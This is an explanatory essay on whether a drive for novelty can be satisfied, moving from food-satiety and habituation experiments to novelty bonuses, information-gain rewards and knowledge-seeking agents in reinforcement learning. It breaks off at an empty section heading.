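# Tiring of each familiar thing without tiring of novelty: whether a drive for new states can be satisfied

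## Having enough of one thing and having enough of everything

Novelty seeking is the tendency of an animal, a person or a computer program to look for situations it has not met before. Psychologists study it under names like curiosity and boredom, and computer scientists build it into learning programs to make them explore. In nearly every version, each situation becomes less attractive as it becomes familiar. This does not imply that the whole drive wears out in the same way, though some novelty-seekers may eventually have had enough novelty.

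A *state* is any situation that an agent (the creature or machine doing the seeking) can be in and can recognise as the same as or different from another. In work on this question, the most closely studied states are mouthfuls of food. Eating is a good first example because it has two distinct stopping points, which researchers have separated in experiments.

### The unexpected second course

The psychologist Barbara Rolls and her co-workers ran the standard experiments on students at Oxford. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981), 32 people tasted eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, chocolate, raisins and white bread, and rated how pleasant each was from +2 to −2. The experimenters then picked one of the eight at random for each person, served more of it than anyone could finish, and told the person to eat until satisfied. Two minutes after the meal,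 everyone tasted and rated all eight foods again. Ratings fell by an average of 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and 0.27 for the other seven. After twenty minutes the gap remained (0.83 against 0.26). The one exception was roast beef, which students still liked after eating it for lunch.

Two minutes is too soon for the body to have absorbed much, so a change in nutritional need can't explain most of the drop. The average rating of the eaten food fell from 0.78 to −0.33, which is closer to indifference than disgust.

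In a second experiment, 24 students ate a first course of either sausages or cheese on crackers, then got an unexpected second course. Those offered the other food took in 2,937 kilojoules (about 700 kilocalories), compared with 1,394 for those offered the same food again. The first courses had been about equal in size, and the more a student's liking for a food had fallen, the less of it they then ate. Rolls and her co-workers called this effect sensory-specific satiety, meaning that a food loses appeal as someone eats it, while foods that look, taste or feel different keep most of theirs.

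If that is right, variety should make people eat more, and it does. *Effects of Food Quality, Quantity, and Variety on Intake* (Rolls, 1995) reports that people offered four very different courses ate 60 percent more than people offered only one of the foods, and that offering four sandwich fillings instead of one raised intake by 33 percent. Smaller differences between foods have smaller effects, and sometimes none. In *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior* (Rolls, Rowe and Rolls, 1982), schoolchildren were given sugar-coated chocolates that differed only in colour. Their liking for the colour they had eaten fell more than their liking for the other colours, but children offered four colours ate no more than children offered one. Offering three shapes of pasta, however, raised intake by 14 percent compared with offering only the eater's favourite shape.

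These are small experiments, mostly on students. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) pooled 30 studies and found that variety had a small to medium effect on intake, about 0.4 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies and the risk of bias was high, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any particular percentage.

### Fullness

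If sensory-specific satiety were the only limit on eating, a person with enough different foods could eat all day. Fullness prevents this because it depends more on how much a person has eaten than on which foods. *Regional Effects of Gastrointestinal Luminal Stimulation on Appetite* describes experiments in which researchers closed the exit from a rat's stomach with a cuff and filled the stomach with either salt water or nutrients. Both reduced the rat's eating by a similar amount. *Gastrointestinal Vagal Afferents and Food Intake* reports that in people, a bag in the stomach holding 400 to 800 millilitres of water reduces eating, and a larger volume reduces it more.

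Stomach volume is only part of what makes people feel they have eaten enough. Iba, Kitano and Iwasaki (2025), in *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding*, point out that a balloon in the stomach makes people feel full but not as if they have had a meal, which also requires nutrients in the small intestine. Still, the stretch adds up across foods. A diner who has eaten enough sausages and cheese has less room for a third dish, even if it is unlike either of them.

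Fullness leaks, as anyone who has found space for pudding knows. *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite* (2025) traced one such leak in mice to the very neurons that promote satiety, which also switch on an appetite for sugar. But fullness and sensory-specific satiety do seem to be different processes, and rats supply some evidence for this. A sound that a rat associates with a particular drink will make it press harder on the lever that earns that drink. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, abolished this effect by giving rats an hour's free access to the drink beforehand. Earlier work had found that a general reduction in hunger leaves the effect intact. (Two other groups had reported that the effect also survives free access to the drink, so the result is not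 settled.)

For novelty to have an equivalent of fullness, something would have to add up newness of every kind, as the stomach adds up volume, and make the next new thing less appealing, whatever it was. Tiredness is the obvious candidate, but it seems to end one bout of exploring rather than the desire to explore. A tourist in the sixth museum of the day may want only to sit down, but is out again the next morning after a night's sleep.

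### Habituation

Food is a complicated example because it also meets a bodily need. Laboratory animals will also work to turn on a light, which meets no bodily need, and they work less and less within a session. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) attributes this decline to habituation rather than a full stomach, since the animal has consumed nothing.

Habituation is a decline in response to a stimulus that comes from repetition, and not from tired senses or tired muscles; *Habituation to pain* traces this wording to a 2009 revision by Rankin and colleagues. Lloyd and colleagues list ten characteristic features, several of which bear directly on novelty:

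- The decline is at least partly specific to the stimulus. Change the stimulus and the response picks up.
- The response recovers, at least partly, if the stimulus stays away for a while.
- A different stimulus can revive the response to the old one, which psychologists call dishabituation. Television during a meal appears to do this to food, and people eat more in front of it.
- Weak stimuli wear out faster than strong ones.
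- Some of the decline can last for days or weeks.

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that an animal's habituation can be tied to the place where it happened.

Researchers disagree about whether sensory-specific satiety is simply habituation to food. *Sensory specific satiety* reports that it occurs over several meals in amnesic patients, so it does not depend on remembering what one ate, which fits a simple, automatic process. But in an interview with Hetherington (2020), *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, Barbara Rolls called it "not simply habituation" and said that a lifetime of learning about foods also plays a part. The dispute need not be settled here, because on either view a person tires of a particular thing or of things like it. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that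 the same kind of specific devaluation probably holds for every type of reward.

It is less clear that people tire of every food they eat repeatedly. Rolls describes studies of military rations in which soldiers' dislike of canned meat lasted three to six months after the study ended, while bread, coffee and desserts kept their appeal no matter how often they were served.

### Local and aggregate satiation

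*Local satiation* is a decline in the appeal of one particular state or stimulus as it becomes familiar. Sensory-specific satiety and habituation are examples. *Aggregate satiation* is a point after which new states of any kind add nothing the agent wants. Fullness is a rough example, though it applies only to food and lasts only until the next meal.

Suppose the appeal of a state depends on *n*, the number of times the agent has already visited that state, and *N*, the number of different states it has visited altogether. Local satiation means that a state's appeal falls as *n* grows. Aggregate satiation means that the appeal of an unvisited state (*n* = 0) falls as *N* grows. Evidence of local satiation does not by itself show that aggregate satiation occurs.

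Now compare two statements:

1. For each state there is a point at which it stops attracting the agent.
2. There is a point at which new states stop attracting the agent.

Statement (2) does not follow from (1), though people infer it without noticing. The inference makes the same mistake as going from "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother". Suppose an agent gets one unit of satisfaction from its first visit to any state and nothing from later visits. Statement (1) is true of this agent, which tires of each state as fast as any agent could, but after a thousand states the next new one still gives it a full unit.

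Quick local satiation increases the demand for new states. Suppose one agent tires of a state after fifty visits and another after one, and each moves on as soon as it tires. Over a thousand visits, the first goes through twenty states and the second goes through a thousand.

The economist Alfred Marshall stated both ideas in a single law. He wrote in *Principles of Economics* that wants come in "endless variety", but that there is "a limit to each separate want". These claims are compatible, and Marshall evidently thought so too.

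The most promising way to get from (1) to (2) is to add the premise that tiring of one thing makes an agent tire of others. This happens to some extent. Students who had eaten sausages liked chicken less, and Rolls reports that orange gelatin made raspberry gelatin less appealing, as tomato soup did consommé. If the effect spread far enough, an agent that had visited many states would already be partly bored with each new one when it arrived. But in the food experiments the effect doesn't spread far, and it sometimes reverses. Rolls and colleagues found that eating sausages or cheese tended to increase people's liking for sweet foods such as cookies and raisins. An argument of this kind for aggregate satiation would need evidence that boredom with some states carries over to very different ones.

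New states could also run out. An agent in a small enough world would then stop finding novelty, but its drive for novelty would be unchanged.

### What "unbounded" can mean

A drive for novelty has *aggregate unboundedness* if there is no limit on the total novelty the agent would go on seeking. People who call a drive unbounded may mean this, or they may mean that the agent seeks novelty at an ever faster rate, or that it needs each new experience to be more intense than the last. Any one of these can be true without the others.

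A reader might want one new novel a week for as long as they live. That adds up to about 520 novels after ten years and about 2,600 after fifty, and the total has no upper limit. The weekly rate stays the same, though, and the books need not get any stranger. If the reader's appetite doubled every year instead, they would want over a thousand novels a week after ten years. Wants can also grow in intensity through *escalation*, a need for stronger stimulation to get the same effect. A climber who attempts only one new route a year, each more dangerous than the last, is escalating even though the number of routes grows slowly. Whether people escalate in this way depends partly on hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure in what one has got used to.

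Ordinary hunger has no limit over a lifetime. Fullness ends a meal, but the eater is hungry again by the next day, so someone who lives twice as long eats roughly twice as much. This isn't alarming because the rate of eating stays within limits, though those limits can shift. Barbara Rolls told Hetherington that rats offered chow plus crackers, cookies and chocolate overate throughout a seven-week study and gained weight. Likewise, a proof that an agent will never stop wanting new states doesn't show how much it wants this week or how extreme the new states have to be.

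### Bounded and satiable

A drive can be bounded without being satiable. It is *bounded* if its total value cannot exceed some fixed figure, even if more is always slightly better. It is *satiable* if the agent can reach full satisfaction at a finite point, after which the drive no longer affects the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent values having seen *N* new states at 1 − e^(−*N*/*k*), where *k* sets how slowly the value grows. The value never exceeds 1. With *k* = 10, it grows as follows:

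| New states seen | Total value | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.9933 | 0.00064 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.0000043 |

The values in the right-hand column shrink quickly but never reach zero, so this agent is bounded but not satiable. A satiable agent might gain 0.02 from each of its first fifty new states and nothing from the fifty-first.

A ceiling on the total value of novelty changes the agent's behavior only when something else competes with novelty or the agent has to weigh gambles. If the bounded agent can choose at each step between a new state and a task worth 0.001, it explores until it has seen 46 new states and then does only the task. Without the task, it explores forever, because even a tiny gain is better than none. If it values only novelty, then in any choice without risk it behaves exactly like an agent that values every new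 state at a full unit, because both always prefer more new states to fewer.

### Novelty in machines that learn by reward

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program observes its situation and acts, and the training software returns a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the software adjusts the program so that actions leading to more reward in the long run become more likely. The method works poorly when reward is rare. A program rewarded only at the exit of a large maze may wander for a very long time before reaching it, and until then it has nothing to learn from.

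A common remedy is to add *intrinsic reward*, which the agent gives itself for exploring or learning, apart from any reward for its task. The simplest kind is a *novelty bonus*, which shrinks each time the agent visits the same state. One widely used formula gives a bonus of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit, which is 1 the first time, 0.71 the second, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. The program now gets a reward for going down a corridor it has not tried, and it eventually finds the exit.

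The bonus is a simple form of local satiation. It closely resembles habituation, except that in this basic form it never recovers with time. The formula counts visits to each state separately and doesn't track how many states the agent has seen altogether, so a first visit earns a bonus of 1 whether the state is the agent's tenth new one or its ten-millionth. The sum of the bonuses depends on how fast they shrink and how many states there are to visit.

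## What novelty rewards add up to

The square root in the 1/√*n* bonus comes from statistics, where the error in an average of *n* noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, added β/√*n* to the estimated value of each action, where *n* is the number of times the program has tried that action in that state and β is a constant. The bonus is largest for rarely tried actions, whose estimates are least certain, and shrinks as the program tries them more. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a bonus of this kind to language models.

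Strehl and Littman wanted a program that learns efficiently, and the square root suits that purpose. Other rates would also make an agent tire of familiar states. The running totals below are for three of them when an agent visits a single state repeatedly, with β set to 1 and every visit counted, whatever the action.

| Visits to one state | Total at 1/√*n* | Total at 1/*n* | Total at 1/*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
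| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 5.19 | 1.635 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 9.79 | 1.6448 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998.5 | 14.39 | 1.6449 |

A reward of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit adds up to about 2√*N* after *N* visits. Each reward is less than 2√*n* − 2√(*n*−1), and these differences sum to 2√*N* because the intermediate terms cancel, so the total can't exceed 2√*N*. A similar argument shows that the total is more than 2√(*N*+1) − 2. Four times as many visits therefore give about twice the total reward, and the total grows without limit.

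The 1/*n* total also grows without limit, though much more slowly. After *N* visits, the next *N* visits each give a reward of at least 1/(2*N*), so every doubling of the visits adds at least a half to the total (in fact about 0.69), and the agent can always double again. The total after *N* visits is close to ln *N* + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The 1/*n*² total always stays below 2. The first visit contributes 1. From the second visit on, 1/*n*² is less than 1/(*n*−1) − 1/*n*, and these differences cancel in the same way, so they add up to less than 1. Leonhard Euler found in the 1730s that the exact limit of the total is π²/6, or about 1.645.

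The total rewards of the 1/√*n* and 1/*n* agents both grow forever, but the second grows so slowly that it is limited for any practical purpose. To collect a total reward of 100 from a single state, the 1/√*n* agent needs about 2,600 visits. The 1/*n* agent needs about 1.5 × 10⁴³, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at a billion visits a second.

### Many states

If the agent takes 10,000 steps in a world of 100 states, it does best by visiting each state 100 times, because the state it has visited least always gives the largest reward. Multiplying the second row of the table by 100 gives the total rewards. These can be compared with the totals from 10,000 steps in which every state is new.

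| 10,000 steps | Total at 1/√*n* | Total at 1/*n* | Total at 1/*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 states, 100 visits each | 1,859 | 519 | 163 |
| 10,000 states, one visit each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The rate makes no difference in the bottom row, because *n* never gets past 1. So a designer who worries that a program is too fond of novelty can't fix this by making it tire faster. Going from 1/√*n* to 1/*n*² cuts the total reward in the familiar world from 1,859 to 163 but doesn't change the total in the endlessly new world. The new world's total rises from about 5 times the familiar world's to about 61 times, which makes the new world relatively more attractive to an agent that can choose between them.

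For the total to have a limit, the payments from each state must add up to a finite sum, and there must be a finite number of states that the agent tells apart. The 1/*n*² agent in the 100-state world meets both conditions. Its ceiling is 164.5, of which it has collected all but about 1 after 10,000 steps, and it could wander the place forever without collecting more than that last 1. Give it an unlimited supply of new states, or change its rate to 1/*n*, and the ceiling disappears. (How many states there are depends on which differences the agent can recognise, which the next section takes up.)

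An unlimited total is less worrying when the agent can also get reward from a task. Suppose the task gives a reward of 0.001 per step, the agent explores whenever the best available bonus is higher, and moving between states takes no extra time. In the 100-state world, the 1/*n*² agent visits each state 31 times and turns to the task after 3,100 steps. The 1/*n* agent takes about 100,000 steps and the 1/√*n* agent about 100 million. All three eventually turn to the task because their bonuses fall below 0.001, even though two of the totals have no limit. In the endlessly new world, none of them ever starts the task.

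### Bonuses that recover

The argument so far assumes that a bonus, once spent, stays spent. In several well-known methods it doesn't.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early one, Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+. Its bonus is proportional to the square root of the time since the program last tried an action in a given state. Sutton tested it on small mazes where a familiar route closes or a shortcut opens, so it makes sense to go back and check. But the bonus recovers whether or not anything has changed. Suppose the program circles 100 states, trying one action in each, and the constant of proportionality is 0.1. It repeats each action after 100 steps, so the bonus is 0.1 × √100 = 1. After the first lap, the program receives 1 per step in a world it already knows perfectly well, as much as the novelty bonus gave when every state was new.

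Habituation in animals also wears off when the stimulus is absent for a while, so Dyna-Q+ is arguably the more lifelike model of boredom. With a bonus that recovers in this way, the total novelty reward has no limit, even in a finite world.

UCB1, a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, has a milder version of the same feature. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the UCB1 bonus as √(2 log *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of plays and *n* is the number of plays on a given machine. While a machine isn't played, *t* increases and *n* stays the same, so the machine's bonus slowly rises again.

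Strehl and Littman's own program stops counting after *m* tries of an action, so the bonus never falls below β/√*m*. With *m* at 10,000 and β at 1, every later try still earns a bonus of 0.01. They capped the count mainly to make their proof work, and found that the program did better in experiments with *m* very large or infinite.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning programs usually give less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. The programmer chooses a discount factor a little below 1, and the program multiplies a reward by this factor once for each step before the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 one step away and about 0.37 a hundred steps away.

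In a world where every state is new and gives a reward of 1, the discounted value *V* is the first reward plus the same endless series starting one step later, discounted by 0.99. So *V* = 1 + 0.99*V*, which gives *V* = 100. If no single reward exceeds 1, no future can have a higher value. Strehl and Littman state the general ceiling as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The 100 is the value of the agent's future rewards measured from its current step, so it doesn't limit the agent's appetite. After 10,000 steps, the agent has visited 10,000 new states, and its future rewards are still worth 100.

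Discounting also doesn't change the agent's preference for new states over familiar ones at the same distance. Under the 1/√*n* rule with a discount factor of 0.99, if two states are both one step away, a new one is worth 0.99 and one due for its hundredth visit is worth 0.099. Changing the discount factor scales both values equally, so the new state is always worth more.

Discounting makes an agent prefer nearby rewards, but it doesn't satisfy the drive for new states. A new state 69 steps away is worth half as much as one next door, so an agent that discounts heavily may stay among nearby states that are already slightly familiar. It will still travel a long way if it can find enough new states. Suppose it can collect a reward of 0.1 per step forever by staying put, for a discounted total of 10. It would still cross up to 229 steps with no reward to reach a region of endless new states.

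The ceiling also depends on the rewards not growing. If each new state gave 2 percent more reward than the one before, the growth would exceed a 1 percent discount and the total would again have no limit. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, construct an extreme case in which each new slot machine has more possible outcomes than the one before, so its first pull gives more information. They let the supply of machines expand so quickly that no discount factor keeps the total finite.

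### Reward for information

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching a new state even if the agent could have predicted everything about it. *Information gain* is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the world, so an agent that seeks it has no reason to visit a state from which it would learn nothing.

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If an agent gives probability *p* to each possible world, its entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the worlds. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes entropy as the expected number of bits, or yes/no answers, needed to identify the environment. An agent that thinks 1,024 worlds are equally likely has an entropy of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A test that rules out half of them leaves 512 worlds and 9 bits, so the agent gains 1 bit. After ten such tests, one world is left and the agent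 has no uncertainty, so it gains nothing from an eleventh.

The total can't exceed the entropy the agent started with, for these reasons:

1. Call the starting entropy *H*₀ and the entropy after each observation *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on. The first observation gains *H*₀ − *H*₁, the second *H*₁ − *H*₂, and the *T*th *H*ₜ₋₁ − *H*ₜ (with *t* = *T*).
2. When these are added together, each entropy in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the starting entropy minus the final entropy remains.
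3. The final entropy can't be below zero, because an agent can't be more certain than certain.
4. The total is therefore at most *H*₀, however long the agent explores.

An agent that asks worse questions still gains 10 bits in total. If it tests the 1,024 worlds one at a time ("is it number 357?"), the first test has an expected gain of only 0.011 bits and the search may take 1,023 tests.

An agent that seeks information can reach an equivalent of fullness, which a novelty bonus doesn't provide. Suppose a corridor has 10,000 rooms, each painted red or blue in one of 1,024 equally likely patterns. An agent with a novelty bonus collects a reward of 1 from every room, 10,000 in all. An agent that seeks information may need only ten well-chosen rooms to work out the pattern, after which it can predict the colour of every room it hasn't seen. The other 9,990 rooms are still new, but they offer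 it no more information. What it learned in some rooms has reduced the appeal of all the others, much as eating sausages and cheese leaves less room for a third dish.

Mathematicians state the limit in terms of *expected* gain because an observation can leave an agent less certain than before. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure of one world and spreads the rest of its belief evenly over 1,023 others, which gives an entropy of about 1.5 bits. If it then finds out that the likeliest world is wrong, its entropy rises to about 10 bits. It has learned something important, but under the definition above this counts as a loss of 8.5 bits. Many researchers therefore measure gain by how far the agent's beliefs moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old), which is never negative. The two measures agree when averaged over everything the agent thinks it might observe.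 Sun and colleagues prove that the expected gains from successive observations add up, so the same ceiling applies to the expected total.

On a particular run, the sum of these movements can exceed the ceiling. If an agent initially gave the true world a one-in-a-million chance, its beliefs move by about 20 bits when it becomes certain of that world, even if its initial entropy was much smaller. Beliefs can also move away and come back. Sun and colleagues simulated an agent learning the odds of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of its step-by-step gains climbed steadily, while the distance between its current and original beliefs went up and down, and the two ended far apart.

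A finite limit on total novelty reward may also be too high to matter in practice. An agent that knows nothing about the contents of a one-terabyte disk has eight trillion bits to learn. At one bit a second, this would take about 250,000 years.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau asked what an agent would do if its only goal were to learn. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate, treats worlds with shorter programs as more likely, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It can't be built because it would need unlimited computing power, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* removes the external reward and gives the agent the goal of exploring its world completely. According to *AIXIjs*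 (2017), one attraction of this approach is that nobody has to invent a reward, because knowledge is an objective quantity once a designer has chosen the possible worlds and their starting probabilities.

Orseau's first versions sought out observations to which they gave a low probability. One of them scores an observation of probability *p* at log₂(1/*p*) bits. This works well in a world without chance, where the agent can only be surprised by what it doesn't yet know. But if the world includes chance, a screen that shows one of 1,024 symbols at random scores 10 bits at every glance, and the agent could watch it forever. A single state can then feed the agent's unlimited appetite without teaching it anything.

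Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. The new agent values an observation by how much it would change the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Once the agent has learned that the screen is random, the next symbol doesn't change those beliefs, so it leaves. They also show that the agent avoids traps it could never escape.

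Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran approximate versions of these agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile dispensed a reward with a probability of 0.75. In one set of runs the agents were given the layout and had to learn only which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. They started with equal odds on each tile, so they had log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to gain. When the surprise-seekers found the dispenser they stayed, because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. Once the information-seeker found it, there was nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and the agent moved at random.

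An agent with no other aims wanders like this when it reaches aggregate satiation. Its drive no longer affects its choices, but it keeps moving because nothing in its design rewards resting.

In other runs the agents also had to learn the layout and how often any dispenser gave a reward. The information-seeker walked past the dispenser and had seen over 90 percent of the maze by step 440. It kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimates. The maze was the same size in both cases, so how much information the agent could gain depended on what it didn't know at the start.

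### When there is no ceiling

The limit can fail when an agent is estimating a probability. Suppose an agent has a coin that may be biased, and it considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Sun and colleagues point out that the expected information from tossing the coin grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, without limit. The bias has endlessly many digits, so the agent can always estimate it more precisely. Halving the error takes four times as many tosses, so each extra bit of information takes four times as many as the one before. Ten bits take about 2.4 million tosses, and twenty take about 2.5 trillion.

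The proof above fails here because the agent starts with infinitely many bits to learn, so the ceiling is infinite. This can happen even when the possible worlds can be numbered in a list, if the list is endless and the agent assigns too much probability to the unlikely ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that an information-seeking agent's total reward over an infinite future may not be finite unless the agent discounts the future or starts with finite entropy.

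A designer can make the entropy finite. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that, like AIXI, considers all computable worlds. They make the odds fall off slightly faster than AIXI does as worlds get more complicated, which guarantees a finite entropy. For the coin, it would be enough to track the bias only to the nearest thousandth, which leaves 1,001 possibilities and just under 10 bits.

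The limit can also fail if the world keeps changing. Suppose the agent wants to learn the positions of ten switches, which amounts to 10 bits. Every night someone tosses a coin to set the new position of one switch, and the agent knows which switch it is. Each morning the agent has 1 more bit to learn, so after 1,000 nights it has gained 1,010 bits. The proof holds only if entropy changes solely when the agent observes something, and here entropy also rises overnight.

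Whether this agent has an endless supply of information depends on what its designer means by "the world". If the world means the current positions of the switches, the supply never ends. The agent of Orseau and colleagues is built to learn which laws its world follows, and a nightly coin toss can be one of those laws. Once the agent has learned that law with certainty, the positions of the switches are noise, like the symbols on the screen. A world that changes in a fixed pattern poses no problem under either meaning, because the agent can learn the pattern and predict the rest.

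An agent can keep reaching new states forever and still gain only a finite amount of information about what kind of world it is in. Cohen and colleagues had worlds with endless new states in mind. They give the example of a chatbot, which never returns to an earlier state because the person it is talking to has always said something more. It would receive the full novelty bonus at every exchange, forever.

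### Exploring forever for a finite reward

Information often runs out gradually. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or lands heads 60 percent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. It has exactly 1 bit to learn. The first toss has an expected gain of about 0.007 bits, and later tosses bring the agent closer to certainty without ever reaching it. This drive is bounded but can't be satisfied, so an agent with no more rewarding option will keep tossing the coin forever.

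Even an agent with another goal may never stop exploring completely. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that mostly pursues reward and explores with a probability proportional to what it expects to learn. They prove that this probability approaches zero over time, but point out that an agent whose chance of exploring at step *t* is 1/*t* still explores infinitely often.

The sums from the start of this section show how. Suppose that at step *t* the agent has a 1/*t* chance of exploring, and that it would gain 1/*t* bits if it did. Its expected gain at that step is 1/*t*² bits, so its expected total over all time is about 1.645 bits. The expected number of explorations is the sum of 1/*t*, which grows without limit. It is about 14 in the first million steps and about 28 in the first trillion.

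Requiring a minimum gain from each exploration would also limit the number of explorations. If an agent with 10 bits to learn explores only when it expects to learn at least 0.01 bits, it can expect to explore at most 1,000 times. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed and Leike's thesis describes, explores when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount and otherwise pursues reward. But Lattimore made the threshold shrink towards zero over time, so that no information would stay too small to look for.

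## What counts as new, and whether it could run out

Novelty bonuses can have a limited total only if the agent has a limited number of states to visit, and that number depends on the rule for deciding when two situations are the same. In the essay "In Praise of Boredom" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human values, considers someone who plays one level of Super Mario Brothers over and over, with slightly different pixel colours each time. Yudkowsky regards this as repetition, and most players would presumably agree.

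A program that compares screens pixel by pixel would count every recoloured screen as a new state, so it would never run short of new states. Each picture on the original Nintendo console had 61,440 pixels. If each pixel can take either of two shades that no player could tell apart, a single picture has 2^61,440 versions, a number about 18,500 digits long.

Human appetite follows a coarser rule. In the Rolls experiments, extra shapes of pasta made people eat more, but extra colours of chocolate didn't.

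### Three rules for sameness

An agent could count a state as new if it differs from every earlier state in any detail, if it differs from all of them by more than a set distance, or if it contains something the agent can learn. The table applies these rules to three cases, with distance measured pixel by pixel.

| | Any detail | More than a set distance | Something to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same level, slightly recoloured | New | Not new | Not new |
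| The next picture of random noise on a television | New | New | Not new |
| A level with an unfamiliar kind of obstacle | New | New | New |

The noisy-television problem, in which an agent that seeks surprise watches a random screen forever, has caused the most trouble in practice. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first rewarded programs for errors in their predictions.

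*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) used the same kind of reward, and its programs learned to play many Atari games without any reward from the games. The experimenters then put a television in a maze and let the program change the channel at random. In theory, the television should distract even a program with a perfect model of its world.

In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television through the maze and can watch it at any time. Each picture is new white noise, so the television effectively has infinitely many channels. Only one of the curious programs tested outscored a program with no curiosity, by 0.9 to 0.85, and even that one got its highest novelty rewards from the television.

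A distance rule doesn't help if it compares pictures pixel by pixel, because two pictures of random noise are usually far apart. Suppose a screen has 200 squares, each black or white at random. Two such pictures differ in 100 squares on average. An agent that ignores any difference of 50 squares or fewer could still collect more than a trillion pictures that each count as new.

Other measures of distance work better. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that measures novelty by how hard it is to reach a state from the ones the agent remembers. A room at the far end of the maze counts as new, but the television's next picture hardly does, because it is only one button press away. An agent rewarded for large changes from one moment to the next could shuttle forever between two very different places. A method called RIDE prevents this by shrinking the reward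 as the agent revisits the same state.

Designers have also tried counting only differences the agent can affect. This rules out a television that plays by itself, but it fails if the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then change what is on the screen.

Like information gain, the third rule avoids the trap because there is nothing to learn from noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) applies it by rewarding a program for improving its predictions rather than for its prediction errors.

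*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares rewards for surprise and for improvement on a 30 × 30 grid. Half of the cells are predictable, and the other half produce 200 random binary digits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, a program that moved at random had an average prediction error of 2.35 on the predictable half. The program rewarded for surprise had an error of 7.11, slightly worse than the best possible prediction of pure noise (7.07), so it had apparently learned nothing useful. The program rewarded for improvement didn't get stuck on the noise, but its error was 2.94, so it had still learned no more than the program that moved at random.

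What an agent can learn also depends on the agent. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a poor learning method can make an orderly world look random. The digits of π are as unpredictable as noise to a program that can't discover the formula, but a better program would find something in them to learn.

Greater understanding can also make different things look the same. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as a new one until it gains access to its own code and sees itself running the same routine every time. Under a coarse enough rule for telling states apart, all games of chess are one state. Yudkowsky answers that boredom should apply at a middle level of description, so that anyone may tire of a particular game but nobody should tire of breathing or thinking.

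### Finer senses and longer reach

The distance rule makes it possible to count states. Suppose a state is a position in a cube with sides of length 1, and the agent treats two positions as different only if they are at least 0.1 apart. About ten positions fit along each edge, so the cube holds roughly 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 distinct states. (The exact number depends on how tightly they are packed and on what happens at the walls.)

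If the agent learns to notice differences of 0.05, about twenty positions fit along each edge and the cube holds roughly 8,000 states. The number is the same if the agent keeps its old senses but gains access to a cube with sides of length 2. In general the number is about (*L*/*r*)³, where *L* is the side length and *r* is the smallest difference that counts. An agent can therefore find more novelty by noticing smaller differences or by exploring a larger space. For example, a wine drinker who learns to tell one vineyard from the next can find new states in the same shop, while one with a less sensitive palate would need to travel to another country to find them.

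The agent can also start noticing another feature of each position, such as its temperature. If it can tell ten temperatures apart, the first cube holds about 10,000 states. Each extra feature also increases the number of states the agent gains from sharper senses. With ten features, halving the smallest difference that counts in each multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

A designer who wants the supply of novelty to be finite has to fix how far the agent can reach, how finely it can sense and which features it attends to. Confining the agent to a limited space isn't enough if it can build a better microscope and detect differences it couldn't detect before.

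### Whether new things create more new things

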